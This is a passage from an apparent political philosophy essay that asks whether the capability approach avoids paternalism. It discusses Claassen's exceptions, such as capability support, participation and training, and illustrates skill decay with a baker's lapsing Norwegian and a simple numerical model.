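The answer is more convincing for some capabilities on the list than for others. A government can defend literacy without claiming that reading is good in itself, because literacy is useful for almost anything a person might want. The believer needs it to read scripture, and the docker could use it to check his lease. Play and relations with other species are harder to defend this way. Even with literacy, the government has to decide how much to spend on it when the same money would pay for nurses. Deneulin's claim may be too strong when applied to a single capability, but it is hard to deny when applied to a whole budget.

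### Is selective provision paternalist?

Suppose the city opens the reading class. The docker can do everything he could do before, and he can now also learn to read. No official has interfered with his liberty in order to stop him from harming himself, so on the narrow definition he has no complaint of paternalism. His taxes help pay for the class, but the city takes them to fund a service that other residents want, not for his own good. Carter's claim that some paternalism remains must rest on a wider idea of paternalism.

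The docker can still complain of perfectionism, which Claassen treats as a separate charge. The city has decided that being able to read is better than being able to surf. If it says so, it also tells him how it regards his way of life. Begon borrows Nussbaum's phrase for this kind of slight, "expressive subordination". It is a real grievance, and being free to skip the class does not remove it.

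The complaint changes if the city closes an existing surfing beach. This is paternalist if the city does it to stop the docker wasting his mornings there, but not if sewage is making other swimmers ill or the city can't afford the lifeguards. An official who ranks capabilities by what people have reason to value, and who thinks surfing worthless, might close the beach for the paternalist reason and report that nobody's capability had shrunk. Sen reasons this way about eradicating malaria, and nearly everyone will agree with him that the lost option was worth nothing. The same reasoning is dangerous when officials apply it to something people want to do.

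A theorist who cares about well-being has a reason to object to the closure. Intropi discusses an argument by the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, who assumes that a good activity improves a person's life only if that person endorses it. People are more likely to endorse an activity when they are free not to do it. Intropi imagines a flight attendant who would gladly have exercised every week anyway, but now does it to keep her job, because the airline would take her off flights if she gained weight. Olsaretti concludes that people should be free to forgo valuable functionings as well as to achieve them.

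But her argument depends on how people in fact react to pressure, and Intropi points out that a person can endorse something even when others force her to do it. If the docker took up reading after the beach closed and came to love it, Olsaretti's reason for keeping the beach open would no longer apply to him. Someone who values freedom whatever its content would still count the closure as a loss. She might accept the loss for the sake of something more important, but she couldn't ignore it on the ground that surfing was never worth doing. Sen and Nussbaum can also object to the closure, because both value liberty, but they can't base that objection on a ranking that gives surfing no value.

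## The objection that functionings have to be promoted as well

Even a government with an undisputed list of capabilities might be unable to secure them without also promoting some functionings. Capability theorists usually answer that governments will need to promote functionings only in exceptional cases. Claassen argues in *Capability Paternalism* that these exceptions are more or less unavoidable, and that some of them may expand until governments promote capabilities alone in very few cases.

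### The exceptions Nussbaum allows

Claassen starts from exceptions that Nussbaum herself makes. One is for people who cannot choose, such as young children. In *Women and Human Development* she also accepted building codes and rules on food, medicines and pollution. Without such rules people would have to inspect every staircase and test every pint of milk themselves, and their health and safety matter to nearly everything else they might choose to do. She concluded more generally that the more a person's other capabilities depend on a functioning, the stronger the case for promoting it.

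Dignity is another exception. Nussbaum imagines a government that gives each citizen a penny, which he can hand back in exchange for respectful treatment. If he keeps it, officials humiliate him. Everybody can afford this, so everybody has the capability to be treated with respect, but the scheme is outrageous. She concludes that a government must actually treat people respectfully. This concedes little to paternalism, because the duty falls on officials and requires nothing of the citizen.

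Affiliation and practical reason are less straightforward, because Nussbaum thinks they organise and pervade all the other capabilities. If a woman's carers feed her well but never let her plan what she eats, they are caring for her as they would for an infant. Perhaps this means only that she must have the chance to plan. But if being well fed is not fully worthy of human dignity without planning, one might conclude that she must actually do some planning.

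Claassen cites Nussbaum's work only up to *Frontiers of Justice*. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum allows fewer exceptions to aiming at capabilities alone. She rejects Arneson's proposal that governments should use their power to make people take up healthy lifestyles, because she and Sen value choice so highly. For adults, she would still require respectful treatment and ban slavery, but she leaves most decisions about hard drugs, risky sports and the sale of organs to ordinary politics. This doesn't answer Claassen, who thinks a capability theory needs such exceptions whether or not its author wants them.

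He sorts the exceptions into five categories. The last column of the table applies the narrow definition of paternalism.

| Category | Reason for promoting the functioning | Example | Type of paternalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of voluntary choice | The person cannot make a sufficiently voluntary choice | Feeding someone with advanced dementia | Soft |
| Capability support | Other capabilities depend on the functioning | Making a man with diabetes take his medicine | Hard, if he refuses voluntarily |
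| Voluntary capability surrender | The person would lose a capability for good | Forbidding the sale of a kidney | Hard, if the seller acts voluntarily |
| Capability participation | The capability lasts only while enough people take part | Compulsory voting | None, if the aim is to protect other people's opportunities |
| Capability training | The capability is hard to have without practice | Compulsory reading practice | Hard, for competent adults who refuse |

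### People who cannot choose

Leaving a choice to someone who can't make it does not make her freer. Robeyns extends the exception for small children to anyone else who cannot make "well-reflected and responsible choices". Read strictly, this would include many adults. For example, a man who buys cigarettes after a row with his wife has not reflected well. The exception stays narrow only if we ask, as Feinberg does, whether a choice is voluntary *enough* given what is at stake.

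Soft paternalism can justify some health and safety rules. A shopper who unknowingly buys contaminated milk hasn't chosen the risk, so a soft paternalist can support taking it off the shelf. But if the shop sells unpasteurised milk with a clear warning and she buys it because she prefers the taste, a ban for her own good is hard paternalism.

Nussbaum thinks even people with severe cognitive disabilities should have the same capabilities as everyone else, with a surrogate exercising some of them on their behalf, for instance by voting. This makes sense for voting, where the surrogate can ask which party would serve the person's interests, but it is less convincing for eating. If a guardian decides whether a man with dementia has lunch, and the only acceptable decision is that he does, the guardian is promoting a functioning rather than a capability.

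### When one functioning supports other capabilities

Capability support applies to competent adults as well. Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes can get his medicine free from a nearby clinic. He knows the risks of going without it, but he stops collecting it. For now he has the capability to control his illness and is choosing not to use it, which is the sort of choice the standard move is supposed to protect. In ten years he may be blind and so have lost the capability to drive, to read print and perhaps to do the job he trained for.

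This is a problem for Nussbaum because she sets a threshold for each capability on her list. The free medicine gives the man an opportunity to *keep* his other capabilities, which is not the same as having them. If the government has to make sure that he has them, it must act before he loses his sight, but if it only has to make sure that he could have had them, providing the medicine is enough. Her threshold is a reason to make him take the medicine, even though her respect for choice is a reason to leave him alone.

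The health economist Afschin Gandjour argued in 2008 that capabilities and functionings in Sen's approach depend on each other, because some functionings are both results of capabilities and prerequisites for them. The dependence can be direct, as when a woman is too ill to get out of bed and vote at the polling station next door. It can also be indirect, because some functionings protect people from mental disorders and negative thoughts, which Gandjour counts as constraints on freedom. For example, a depressed man may have friends nearby and a free evening but be convinced that nobody wants to see him.

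Gandjour concluded that policy should ensure that everyone has an initial endowment of mental and physical health, education and other functionings that affect capabilities. This demand is fairly modest, since a government can meet much of it during childhood and then offer treatment to adults. Ensuring an *initial* endowment doesn't settle what to do about someone like the man with diabetes, who had his health and is letting it go. Depression is a harder case because the illness itself may stop a person from accepting help. But to the extent that it does, his refusal is not voluntary, and a soft paternalist can already justify stepping in.

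### Giving up a capability for good

A woman who sits out one election can still vote in the next, but she loses that ability if she sells her vote for life. A government that aimed at functionings would have a reason to object to both decisions, because she doesn't vote in either case, while one that aimed at capabilities would have a reason to object only to the sale. Claassen calls decisions like the sale voluntary capability surrender, a category in which he includes suicide, drug use and selling organs.

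Permanently losing an option can't be enough to justify interference, because people give up options this way all the time. Someone who spends her twenties training as a surgeon will probably never be a concert violinist. Capability theorists could reply that playing concerts is not on the list of central capabilities, and that they worry only about people who fall below the threshold for a capability on the list.

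Selling a kidney is a poor example of that, because most people with one kidney can live much as they did before. And a man who gives a kidney to his sister loses as much as a man who sells one to a stranger, yet hospitals welcome the gift. Anyone who wants to forbid only the sale needs a further reason, such as the worry that sellers are desperate for money. If desperation makes the choice less than voluntary, the ban may be soft paternalism.

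Drugs can damage a person's ability to choose, so his hundredth dose may be much less voluntary than his first. A hard paternalist can stop him at the start, but a soft paternalist who thinks the first dose is voluntary enough has to let him take it and can step in only later, when he may be harder to help.

Suicide ends every capability at once, so a capability theorist seems to have the strongest possible reason to prevent it. But the entry for life on Nussbaum's list excepts lives "so reduced as to be not worth living". A man in the last weeks of a painful illness who wants to die is therefore not obviously giving up anything her list protects.

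Nussbaum thinks that existing compromises in this area don't always make sense. Her example is alcohol, which is legal although it is extremely destructive. She finds it plausible to impose reasonable safety rules on adults, unless the rules remove a freedom so important that life without it would be incompatible with human dignity. She doubts that boxing without gloves is often such a freedom. This leaves voters to decide how much hard paternalism to accept. Begon's theory in *Policy Without Paternalism* is meant to avoid paternalism altogether, and Begon tests it on the cases of voluntary slavery and voluntary amputation.

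### When a capability depends on other people taking part

Claassen's category of capability participation covers practices that survive only if enough people take part, such as choirs and elections. A citizen's capability to help choose her government is worth little if so few others vote that nobody respects the result. A government that wants to preserve such a capability may therefore have to promote the functioning too, by getting people to take part.

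The economist Kaushik Basu pointed out in 1987 that what is open to one person depends on what others choose. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, illustrate this with a party where a hundred guests share ten chairs. Most guests prefer to stand, and one chair stays empty all evening, so it seems right to say that each guest is free to sit. Their second example is a train compartment with a hundred passengers and ten seats, one of which stays empty because everyone is too polite to take it. An observer would see the same thing as at the party, but it seems wrong to say that each passenger is free to sit, because many of them want the seat.

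At the party, each guest is free to sit because others don't. If the host made everyone who could sit do so, he would take that freedom away. Basu's point therefore shows that people's capabilities depend on one another, but not that a government should make people function. Whether more participation helps depends on whether people are sharing something scarce or keeping something going.

Even when other people's behaviour deprives someone of a capability, the remedy may not require anyone to function in a particular way. Basu and López-Calva present economist Anthony Atkinson's model of a village with only one bicycle seller. Suppose the villagers earn between 80 and 200 over the life of a bicycle, and a bicycle would let each of them earn half as much again by working in the next village. It costs 30 to make and would bring even the poorest worker an extra 40. But the seller makes the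 most profit by charging 65, halfway between the cost and the 100 that a bicycle is worth to the richest worker, so anyone who earns less than 130 goes without. If the top income rises to 240, the most profitable price rises to 75, and a man who earns 140 can no longer gain by buying a bicycle, although nothing about him has changed. Competition between sellers would bring the price down to 30 and solve the problem without requiring anyone to ride a bicycle.

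Participation does matter for vaccination. Suppose that each person with a certain disease would infect 15 others if nobody were immune. Outbreaks die out once more than 14 in 15 people (about 93%) are immune, because each case then leads to less than one new case on average. Some people can't have the vaccine, such as newborn babies and some patients with weak immune systems. Their capability to be healthy, and to go to a shop or a school without serious risk, depends on a functioning of the people around them, namely being vaccinated.

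Requiring vaccination to protect the babies and patients is not paternalist, for the same reason that a drunk-driving law is not, but requiring it to protect the adults who refuse is. The same vaccine usually protects both groups. But a law that made competent adults have a tetanus jab for the sake of their own health would be paternalist, and a government couldn't defend it by pointing to herd immunity, because people don't catch tetanus from each other.

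The argument from participation also doesn't justify requiring everyone to take part, since a practice usually needs only *enough* people. In a town of 10,000, with a vaccine that always works, the disease would die out even with about 660 people unvaccinated. If 200 people can't have the vaccine, about 460 others can still refuse it. Similarly, an election can still work if the Amish don't vote. Sometimes very few participants are enough. Basu and López-Calva describe work by Basu and James Foster on households in which only one person can read and the others still get some of the benefits of literacy.

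Participation is therefore a better objection to aiming at capabilities rather than functionings than to the claim that the capability approach avoids paternalism. It gives the government a reason to promote functionings, but mainly for the sake of other people. Someone who is required to vote may still resent it, especially if his religion forbids voting. He can seriously complain that the requirement restricts his liberty, but not that it is paternalistic.

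### Can the exceptions spread?

Claassen thinks that support, participation and training can each extend across a whole list of capabilities. Nussbaum says that the capabilities on her list support one another in many ways. Her ten headings allow ninety ways in which one could support another, and ten of these, one for each heading, are enough to give a government some reason to promote functioning in every area. Such links are not hard to find. Play relieves stress, which is good for health. Walking a dog is also good for health, and is a way of living in relation to another species. Health helps people keep their jobs, and friends help them find new ones.

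Political life, worship and most games need other people, so one person's capability to take part depends on others actually doing so. Other capabilities depend on training, because people get worse at some things without practice. A government that required every functioning on which some capability depends would make its citizens keep fit, make friends, play and vote. Each rule would protect some capability, but together the rules would impose a way of life that the government had chosen.

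Most of these rules would rest on a bad inference. The fact that friends often tell each other about jobs doesn't show that the government must make people have friends. A shy woman can use a job centre instead, so she doesn't need friends to find work, even if they would help. Making her attend a weekly social evening may not help either, because people who are forced to attend may not become friends. Even if it worked, it would take up an evening a week that she could have used for something she cares about.

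Sometimes the benefit comes from having a capability rather than from exercising it. The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit use the term "fertile functioning" for a functioning that tends to promote other capabilities, and give affiliation as an example. Nussbaum objects that they don't make clear whether the benefit comes from having relationships or from being able to form them. The distinction matters for land ownership, which she notes can protect a woman from domestic violence and give her a way out of a marriage. If her husband behaves better because he knows she *could* leave, she benefits from an option she never uses, and it would be absurd to require her to leave.

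In other cases an option helps only if the person uses it. Vasanti had borrowed from her brothers, who could have demanded the money back or turned her out of the house at any time. Nussbaum calls access to credit a fertile capability, but Vasanti became secure and free of her brothers only because she took a loan from a women's organisation. Still, nobody had to make her borrow. She needed a lender, and once she had one she could see for herself that the loan was a good idea.

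The inference is much stronger for the man with diabetes. He needs treatment to keep his sight, and access to treatment alone won't protect his eyes. The medicine works just as well if he takes it under protest, and he can't get his sight back by changing his mind later. So if protecting a capability ever justifies compulsion, it should in a case like this. But the medical facts show only what he will lose without treatment. Whether the government may overrule him depends on whether hard paternalism is ever acceptable, and we can't settle that by showing how capabilities depend on each other.

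Few of the connections on Nussbaum's list are as close as this one, so the exceptions should extend to fewer cases than Claassen fears. But health alone includes many such cases, since smoking, drinking, diet and exercise all affect how long people keep their other capabilities. These effects are large across a population, though uncertain for any one person. A government that compelled people to take the medicine would have to explain why it didn't also compel them to change these habits.

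The capability approach itself could give a government one reason to limit the functionings it requires. Every requirement takes some alternative out of a person's capability set, and requiring a functioning in every area would leave her with only one combination of functionings. A government that cares about capability must therefore count each requirement as a loss. But officials who weighed requirements separately might approve a mandatory daily pill, half-hour walk and evening in company, because each takes little from a person's freedom.

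## Capabilities that are gained and kept only by using them

Capability training is the hardest of Claassen's exceptions to confine to unusual cases, because people generally learn by doing and get worse at what they stop doing. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum concedes that developing an internal capability often requires practising the function. Children become able to read by reading, for example. Nussbaum uses the point to defend compulsory schooling. Claassen extends it to adults, who lose abilities that they don't practise. If the need for practice justifies making children read, it seems to justify making adults read too.

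Unlike the girl, the woman can already make a sufficiently voluntary choice, which makes compulsion much harder to defend in her case. But she can still forget what she has learned. In *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?* (2018), the philosopher Jens Peter Brune objects that Nussbaum makes the link between capability and functioning look peculiar to childhood. He points to adults who learned to read and write but lost the skill after years without practice. He thinks the link lasts into old age and covers abilities as different as swimming, doing arithmetic, keeping up friendships and solving legal cases.

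### Four ways in which a capability can depend on use

People need practice to acquire many capabilities. Aristotle, in Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, contrasts skills with the senses. We have sight before we use it, but people become builders by building and learn the lyre by playing it. Brune adds that part of any such skill is tacit, so a learner can pick that part up only through her own clumsy attempts. For example, someone may know the whole theory of cycling and still fall off a bicycle.

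Several capabilities on Nussbaum's list don't have to be acquired through practice. A woman doesn't have to practise being safe from assault, and she can be able to own land without having owned any before. Where practice is necessary, most of it takes place in childhood, when Nussbaum already accepts compulsion. So the need for practice does little to weaken her position on adults.

Capabilities that are lost without practice pose a harder problem for the approach than capabilities that take practice to gain. Suppose a baker from Portugal settles in Norway and learns Norwegian well enough to deal with doctors, landlords and officials by herself. Then she takes a job in a bakery where everyone speaks Portuguese, and after a few years she can't follow a phone call from the hospital. She is a competent adult and nobody has taken anything from her, but she has lost a capability that matters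 for her health, her home and her chances of taking part in politics.

Some people stop practising because they have no opportunity. Brune describes a skilled carpenter in a Manila slum who has only plastic sheeting and corrugated metal to build with. If this goes on long enough, he may lose the skill as well as the chance to use it. He needs timber, and a government that helps him get it is doing what Nussbaum recommends. The baker's case is different because she could join a free conversation group and doesn't.

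Using practical reason, which for Nussbaum includes reflecting on how to plan one's life, seems to be part of having the capability. Austin, in *Turning Capabilities into Functionings*, says practical reasoning involves developing a conception of the good, meaning the kind of life a person values and has reason to value. A woman who has never thought about how to live has no such conception to draw on when she wants one. A government that wants every citizen to have this capability therefore wants every citizen to have done some reflecting, though they need not keep doing it. A nun who thought hard before taking her vows, and has mostly obeyed since, may have exercised practical reason as fully as anyone.

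Aristotle's remark about builders concerns how people acquire a skill. We would hardly call a man a builder if he had never built anything, but a builder who takes a month off can still build. So using the skill is not part of having it in the way that some reflection is part of practical reason.

Finally, a person may have to try something to make an informed choice about it. A man who has never been in the water can't know whether he would enjoy swimming. He might find out in one afternoon at a pool, and if he never goes, he can still take lessons next year. The trial improves his choice without creating or preserving the option. The need to try things is also a weak reason for compelling people to do them. Nobody has time to try everything, and some experiments, such as having a child, can't be undone. If not knowing what an activity is like made a refusal involuntary, hardly anyone could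 voluntarily refuse anything new.

### Freedom as opportunity and freedom as exercise

In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985, first published in 1979), Charles Taylor distinguishes two concepts of freedom. On an *opportunity concept*, a person's freedom depends on the options open to her, whether or not she takes them. On an *exercise concept*, she is free only to the extent that she has actually determined the shape of her own life. A woman with savings, good health and a passport might have spent twenty years in jobs that her uncle picked for her. She would have a great deal of freedom on the opportunity concept but not much on the exercise concept.

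Capability looks like an opportunity concept, and Robeyns classifies capabilities as opportunity freedoms, though she thinks Taylor's version is too narrow because it counts only external obstacles. In her example, the men in a community aggressively teach girls and women that their place is in the house. There may be jobs in the nearest city and a bus to get there, but these women have much less of a capability to take such a job than women from a more liberal community. Taylor holds that anyone who counts internal obstacles like these has already brought part of the exercise concept into the opportunity concept.

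Capability theorists count internal obstacles, since a combined capability includes skills and traits as well as outside conditions. They can still define capability as an opportunity. As long as the baker can speak Norwegian, she has the option of speaking it, even on days when she says nothing. But if she still has that option a year later, it is partly because of what she did during the year.

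The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* uses doors to compare two views of liberty. On one view, liberty is about how many doors are open to a person. On the other, it is more about going through the right doors for the right reasons. If some doors jam when nobody uses them, even a theorist who cares only about how many are open has to care whether people go through them. She still doesn't have to care why they do, since a baker who chats in Norwegian out of boredom keeps the language as well as one who does it out of civic duty.

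### The dilemma

The problem for the standard move can be set out in three premises and a conclusion, where C is a capability and F is the corresponding functioning:

1. The government must secure C for every citizen throughout her adult life.
2. An adult keeps C only if she practises F.
3. Some competent adults will choose not to practise F, even when they have every opportunity to do so.
4. Therefore the government must either promote F against the will of these adults or let C lapse.

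The government is practising hard paternalism if it makes the baker attend the conversation group for her own good, but if it doesn't make her attend, she falls below the threshold it was supposed to guarantee. Encouragement may reduce the number of people in her position, but some will ignore it.

The first premise fits Nussbaum better than Sen. As Nussbaum points out, Sen uses neither a threshold nor a fixed list, so he can record the baker's loss as a reduction in her capability without having to conclude that the government failed in its duty. Nussbaum sets a threshold that citizens are guaranteed, and it would be strange if that guarantee ended when a citizen turned thirty.

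The second premise is true of some capabilities and false of others, and how much practice each one needs is an empirical question. A few people are enough to make the third premise true, but it is less plausible where people get the practice in ordinary life. Most people who can read will see street signs, bills and messages every day, even if they never open a book. The baker is vulnerable because her daily life no longer includes Norwegian. A government could change that without ordering her to do anything, for example by helping her find a job in a bakery with Norwegian colleagues, though she may prefer to stay where she is.

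Some forms of compulsion are not paternalist because their purpose is reciprocity rather than the person's own good. Robeyns argues that a government with generous welfare rights may ask the people who benefit from them to master or maintain certain functionings, such as reading, writing or speaking a language that they need for work. If other people pay for the baker's unemployment benefit, they can fairly expect her to stay employable. Robeyns adds that the government must distinguish people who could learn the language but don't from people who are unable to, which may be very hard in practice. The argument might justify requiring a woman who claims benefits to learn Norwegian, but it would be hard to extend it to swimming, or to a woman who supports herself.

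When the baker is made to practise for her own good, her defender can't rely on Sen's accounting, since the practice may well leave her with more freedom over her lifetime. Robeyns reports philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between *option freedom*, which concerns the alternatives a person has, and *agency freedom*, which concerns her standing in relation to other people. The traditional example of someone without agency freedom is a slave, who is subject to his master's will even if his master allows him a good deal. A compulsory class on Tuesday evenings is nothing like slavery, but it lets an official decide how the baker spends those evenings. She can object to that even if she agrees that the class will increase her options.

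Compulsion also might not work. Aristotle observes that playing the lyre produces both good and bad players, depending on how they play. If the baker spends the hour mumbling and looking at the clock, the government will have overridden her choice without preserving her Norwegian. Aristotle himself did not object to governments training their citizens. He thought that lawgivers make citizens good by forming their habits, and that every lawgiver wants to do this. Nussbaum draws on Aristotle, but she can't adopt this part of his view without giving up her restriction to capabilities.

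### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows how the timing matters. The numbers are invented. Suppose that the baker's Norwegian falls by 5% a week, that an hour's practice adds 1 point, and that she needs 20 points to deal with a doctor or a landlord by herself. Then:

skill next week = 0.95 × skill this week + hours of practice

At 20 points she loses 1 point a week, so one hour of practice a week is enough to hold her there. Suppose that she starts with 40 points and stops practising altogether:

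| Weeks without practice | Skill | Can she manage by herself? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | Yes |
| 13 | 20.5 | Yes |
| 14 | 19.5 | No |
| 27 | 10.0 | No |
| 52 | 2.8 | No |

She loses the capability in week 14, although she still has nearly half her skill. After a year she has about 2.8 points left. If she then practises five hours a week, her skill rises to 7.6, 12.3, 16.6 and 20.8 points, so she regains the capability after four weeks.

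Relearning takes her 20 hours. To stay above the threshold all year, she would have needed no practice for the first 13 weeks and then about an hour a week, or between 38 and 39 hours in total. If she had known that she wouldn't need Norwegian that year, it would have been more efficient to forget it and relearn it. But that plan leaves her unable to manage by herself for 42 weeks, and people don't usually know in advance when the hospital will ring.

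The model also shows why a government can't require practice in everything. If 30 abilities each need an hour of practice a week, a citizen who has to keep them all will spend 30 hours a week practicing. She could keep any one of them, but keeping them all would leave her very little time to use them or do much else. A government that cares about the combinations open to her has to let some abilities lapse, and it needs a way to decide which ones.

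### Is letting a capability lapse a choice like any other?

The best reply to the dilemma rejects the first premise. A defender of the standard move can say that the government owes people the opportunity to practise, and that we should judge whether they have it over their whole lives. At thirty-five, the baker could have gone to the conversation group and spoken Norwegian at sixty, but she preferred to spend those evenings singing in a Portuguese choir. At sixty she has fewer options than she might have had, but the loss comes from a choice that the government was right to leave to her.

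This reply is legitimate because a capability set already contains combinations of functionings, and a theorist can consider combinations that stretch over decades. Compulsory practice would have removed the life with the choir from the baker's capability set. A government that looked only at what she could do at sixty would overlook this loss.

Brune gives some support to judging people's freedom over time. He thinks the usual picture of capability is too static because it shows a person choosing at one moment from a given stock of options. In his more dynamic view, people often develop further capabilities by choosing to use the ones they have. Suppose that local activists use their political freedom to stop a road that would destroy a marsh. By doing so, they also keep their capability to live in relation to nature, which, like political freedom, is on Nussbaum's list. If they had stayed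 at home, they would presumably have lost it.

Brune's conclusion is the opposite of the defender's. He thinks the simple picture overestimates how much the distinction between capabilities and functionings protects against paternalism, because when people learn an ability by doing, having it can't be cleanly separated from using it. Both conclusions are compatible with his example, in which the activists were free to stay at home but would have been less free later if they had. Anyone who gives the whole-life reply has to show that the loss of later freedom is acceptable when people bring it about themselves.

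This is easy to show when relearning is quick. In the model, even a baker whose Norwegian has dropped to zero can get back above 20 points by practising five hours a week for five weeks. She can't answer the telephone in Norwegian tonight, but she could by next month, so she still has the capability, though she needs time before she can use it. Whether that is enough depends on how much notice she gets. Five weeks is soon enough for a hospital appointment three months away, but not for an eviction notice that she has to contest within fourteen days. For emergencies, the government could pay for an interpreter, which would interfere with her much less than making her practise conversation all her life.

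The government does have to keep the opportunity open. A free course at age twenty-five, with no help for anyone who later wants to return, would not secure the capability over a whole life. The reply therefore requires more public provision than a single fair chance, but not compulsion.

The reply is weaker when people can't get the capability back. Suppose we change the model so that an hour's practice adds a full point only while the baker has at least 10 points. Below that, she understands so little that an hour adds only a tenth of a point. Keeping the capability still takes one hour a week. If she stops practising, she can recover through week 27 by practising for five hours a week. From week 28, the same five hours add only half a point a week, which is what she would lose each week at 10 points, so she can never get above that level. If she can't spare more than five hours a week,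 she has lost the capability for good. With six hours a week she could still recover, but if she returned to the class after a year, it would take her 32 weeks.

The defender can still say that the baker had her chance, just as a surgeon once had the chance to become a violinist. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint that society treated the baker unfairly, but she remains unable to talk to her doctor. The government would be providing only an opportunity to keep the capability, as free medicine does for the man with diabetes. That is a much weaker goal than securing the capability itself, which is supposed to be part of a life worthy of human dignity.

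Even if making the young baker practise protects the woman she will be at sixty, we shouldn't count that as preventing harm to someone else and conclude that it isn't paternalist. Smokers and people who don't save for retirement also harm their older selves. If this counted as harm to others, a government could force adults to live prudently in almost every respect and deny that it was interfering for their own good.

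People may also lose a capability without noticing. In the original model, the baker drops from 40 points to 38 in her first week without practice, and she can still do everything she needs to do. She skips the conversation group once because it is raining, and the next time because her sister is visiting. She may never decide to give up Norwegian, only to stay at home on particular evenings, yet the whole-life reply treats the lapse as her choice.

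Because the baker doesn't know what she is losing, a soft paternalist has some reason to intervene, but only in limited ways. Brune points out that nobody can tell how far a person has developed a capability without looking at the relevant functionings, so the baker may need to try a conversation in Norwegian to find out how much she remembers. A government that required a ten-minute test every three months would be interfering briefly to make sure she knows, as Mill's bystander does with the man at the damaged bridge. If she learns that her Norwegian is nearly gone and still prefers the choir, the soft paternalist has no reason to make her practise.

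The whole-life reply is weakest when the ability that lapses is the ability to choose. Brune calls this a second-order capacity, because people use it to decide among their other capabilities. Suppose a man lets his older brother choose his job, his flat and how he spends his money. At twenty-five the arrangement is voluntary, and he could end it. After thirty years he may find it frightening to decide anything. If he now says that he wants the arrangement to continue, it is less clear that we should regard this as his own choice. This is a problem for the whole-life reply because it appeals to his choices, and he has missed the practice he needed for the later ones to count as his own.

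As with drugs, a soft paternalist may have to wait until the man is already hard to help. This gives a government a stronger reason to protect practical reason than to protect the baker's Norwegian, but compulsion isn't necessarily a good way to do so. An official who orders the man to make his own decisions is making a decision for him, and if the man obeys, he may just come to depend on the official instead of his brother. Most adults also get plenty of practice in choosing without being made to, so complete dependence like his should be rare.

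A defender who relies on the whole-life reply also changes what the government guarantees. Brune argues that skills and outside opportunities can vary separately to some extent, so a theory meant to secure both needs a threshold for each. The whole-life reply keeps the threshold for opportunity but drops the one for adult skill. Brune thinks theorists who emphasise outside opportunities tend towards Rawls's view that justice concerns rights, opportunities and income, while those who want to develop people's abilities will always have to promote functionings.

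The defender can aim at real opportunities to practise without adopting Rawls's position in full. A baker who is hard of hearing may need a private tutor where her colleagues need only a weekly group, and a government with this aim will pay for the tutor. But it will no longer be promising every adult a combined capability, as Nussbaum does.

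## Two replies: accept functionings as a target, or redefine capabilities

Begon recounts two opposing criticisms of Nussbaum's early writings. Some readers feared that governments would impose her picture of a flourishing life, and wanted her to give it up. Others thought that anyone with such a picture should care whether people actually flourish, not only whether they can. Nussbaum moved towards the first group. But the need for practice makes both complaints more serious, because a government that doesn't intervene may secure neither the functioning nor the capability, while one that does has to overrule somebody.

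A theorist can take either complaint further than Nussbaum did. She can accept that functionings are sometimes a proper target for adults, and defend any paternalism that results. Or she can keep the emphasis on choice and redefine capabilities, so that having one no longer means being able to do some approved thing.

Suppose a shepherd left school able to read a newspaper slowly. Her work keeps her outdoors, and her husband deals with the post. She has never gone to the free reading group in the village because she dislikes reading and would rather be with her dogs. At forty-five she can no longer get through a letter. She is a competent adult who had every chance to practise and knew that her reading was getting worse. What may a government do about her reading?

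### Benefits that people do nothing to get

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen used "capability" for two different things. In a 1993 essay that borrows the title of Sen's lecture "Equality of What?", Cohen agreed that we should look at what goods do for people, rather than at the goods themselves or the pleasure they bring. But he argued that goods do more than give people abilities. Milk nourishes a baby and a blanket keeps her warm, although she can neither feed nor clothe herself. When a government kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria, residents become safer without doing anything. Cohen called the condition that goods put people in "midfare", because it comes after having the goods and before any pleasure in them.

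Cohen concluded that talk of capability gives too "athletic" a picture of well-being, as if people got what is good for them only by exercising their powers. Sen counts the residents' escape from malaria as a gain in freedom, since they can now live as they would choose to. Cohen thought this used the word "freedom" too broadly. If freedom covers whatever a person would have chosen, it no longer means that she controls what happens to her, but if it does mean control, it leaves out much of what makes her life go well.

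The shepherd gets many of reading's benefits in this passive way. Her husband reads out a letter from the hospital, and she turns up on the right day. Her midfare might show hardly any loss, even though a survey of her abilities would record a serious one. So accepting functionings as a target doesn't have to mean making her read. A government that cares about achievements should first ask which achievements reading was supposed to bring her, and whether she already has them.

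Cohen's objection does weaken one defence against paternalism. If people can benefit from what they neither chose nor did, we can't conclude that a benefit is worthless to the shepherd just because she didn't bring it about herself. Someone who opposes forcing it on her has to explain why the force itself is wrong.

### A theory that cares how lives go

Arneson draws a more radical conclusion in *Perfectionism and Politics* (2000). If the quality of people's lives is what ultimately matters, then "capability provision that in no way enhances anyone's life is pointless" (quoted by Begon). Suppose a county opens a reading room in a valley where nobody wants one, and it stands empty for thirty years. The residents have had an extra opportunity all that time, but it is hard to see what good it has done them.

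Begon replies that capability theorists are not ultimately concerned with quality of life in this sense. If they were, they would be welfarists, who judge a society by how well off its members end up. She points out that denying someone the capability to vote would be unjust even if he doesn't value it and never wants to use it.

This example is less decisive than it looks, because a man who never votes can still gain from having the vote. Politicians may pay more attention to his street, and his neighbours can't treat him as someone who doesn't count. Arneson could count these benefits as part of how well the man's life goes. A proper test of the disagreement needs an opportunity that benefits nobody, like the empty reading room, and in that case Arneson's view is quite attractive. But if a county refused such a room only to the valley's one Catholic family, who had no more interest in it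 than anyone else, many people would still say that the county had wronged them.

Arneson's view would in principle permit compulsory practice for the shepherd, if her life would go enough better as a result. But he also counts a person's interest in running her own life, so he would have to weigh the gain against her lost evenings and her resentment. The practice might save her from being poisoned if she mixes sheep dip by herself from a label she can't read. But if her husband always reads the label to her, practice would benefit her very little, and compulsion would be hard to defend.

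The same reasoning could justify closing the reading group if that made nobody's life worse. Someone who judges policies by how lives go is therefore more willing than Nussbaum to compel people, and less committed to keeping an unused opportunity open.

### Secure functionings

Wolff and de-Shalit argue that secure functionings are what matter for the most disadvantaged people. Robeyns explains that, on this view, the risk of losing a functioning makes a person worse off even if the loss never happens. Two tenants may live in equally warm and dry flats, but if only one can be evicted at a month's notice, she is worse off from the day she moves in.

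The shepherd gets her letters read only while her husband is alive, at home and honest with her. If he dies, she loses access to her post just when the bank, the pension office and the undertaker start writing to her. An official who looked only at her present functionings would find nothing wrong until then.

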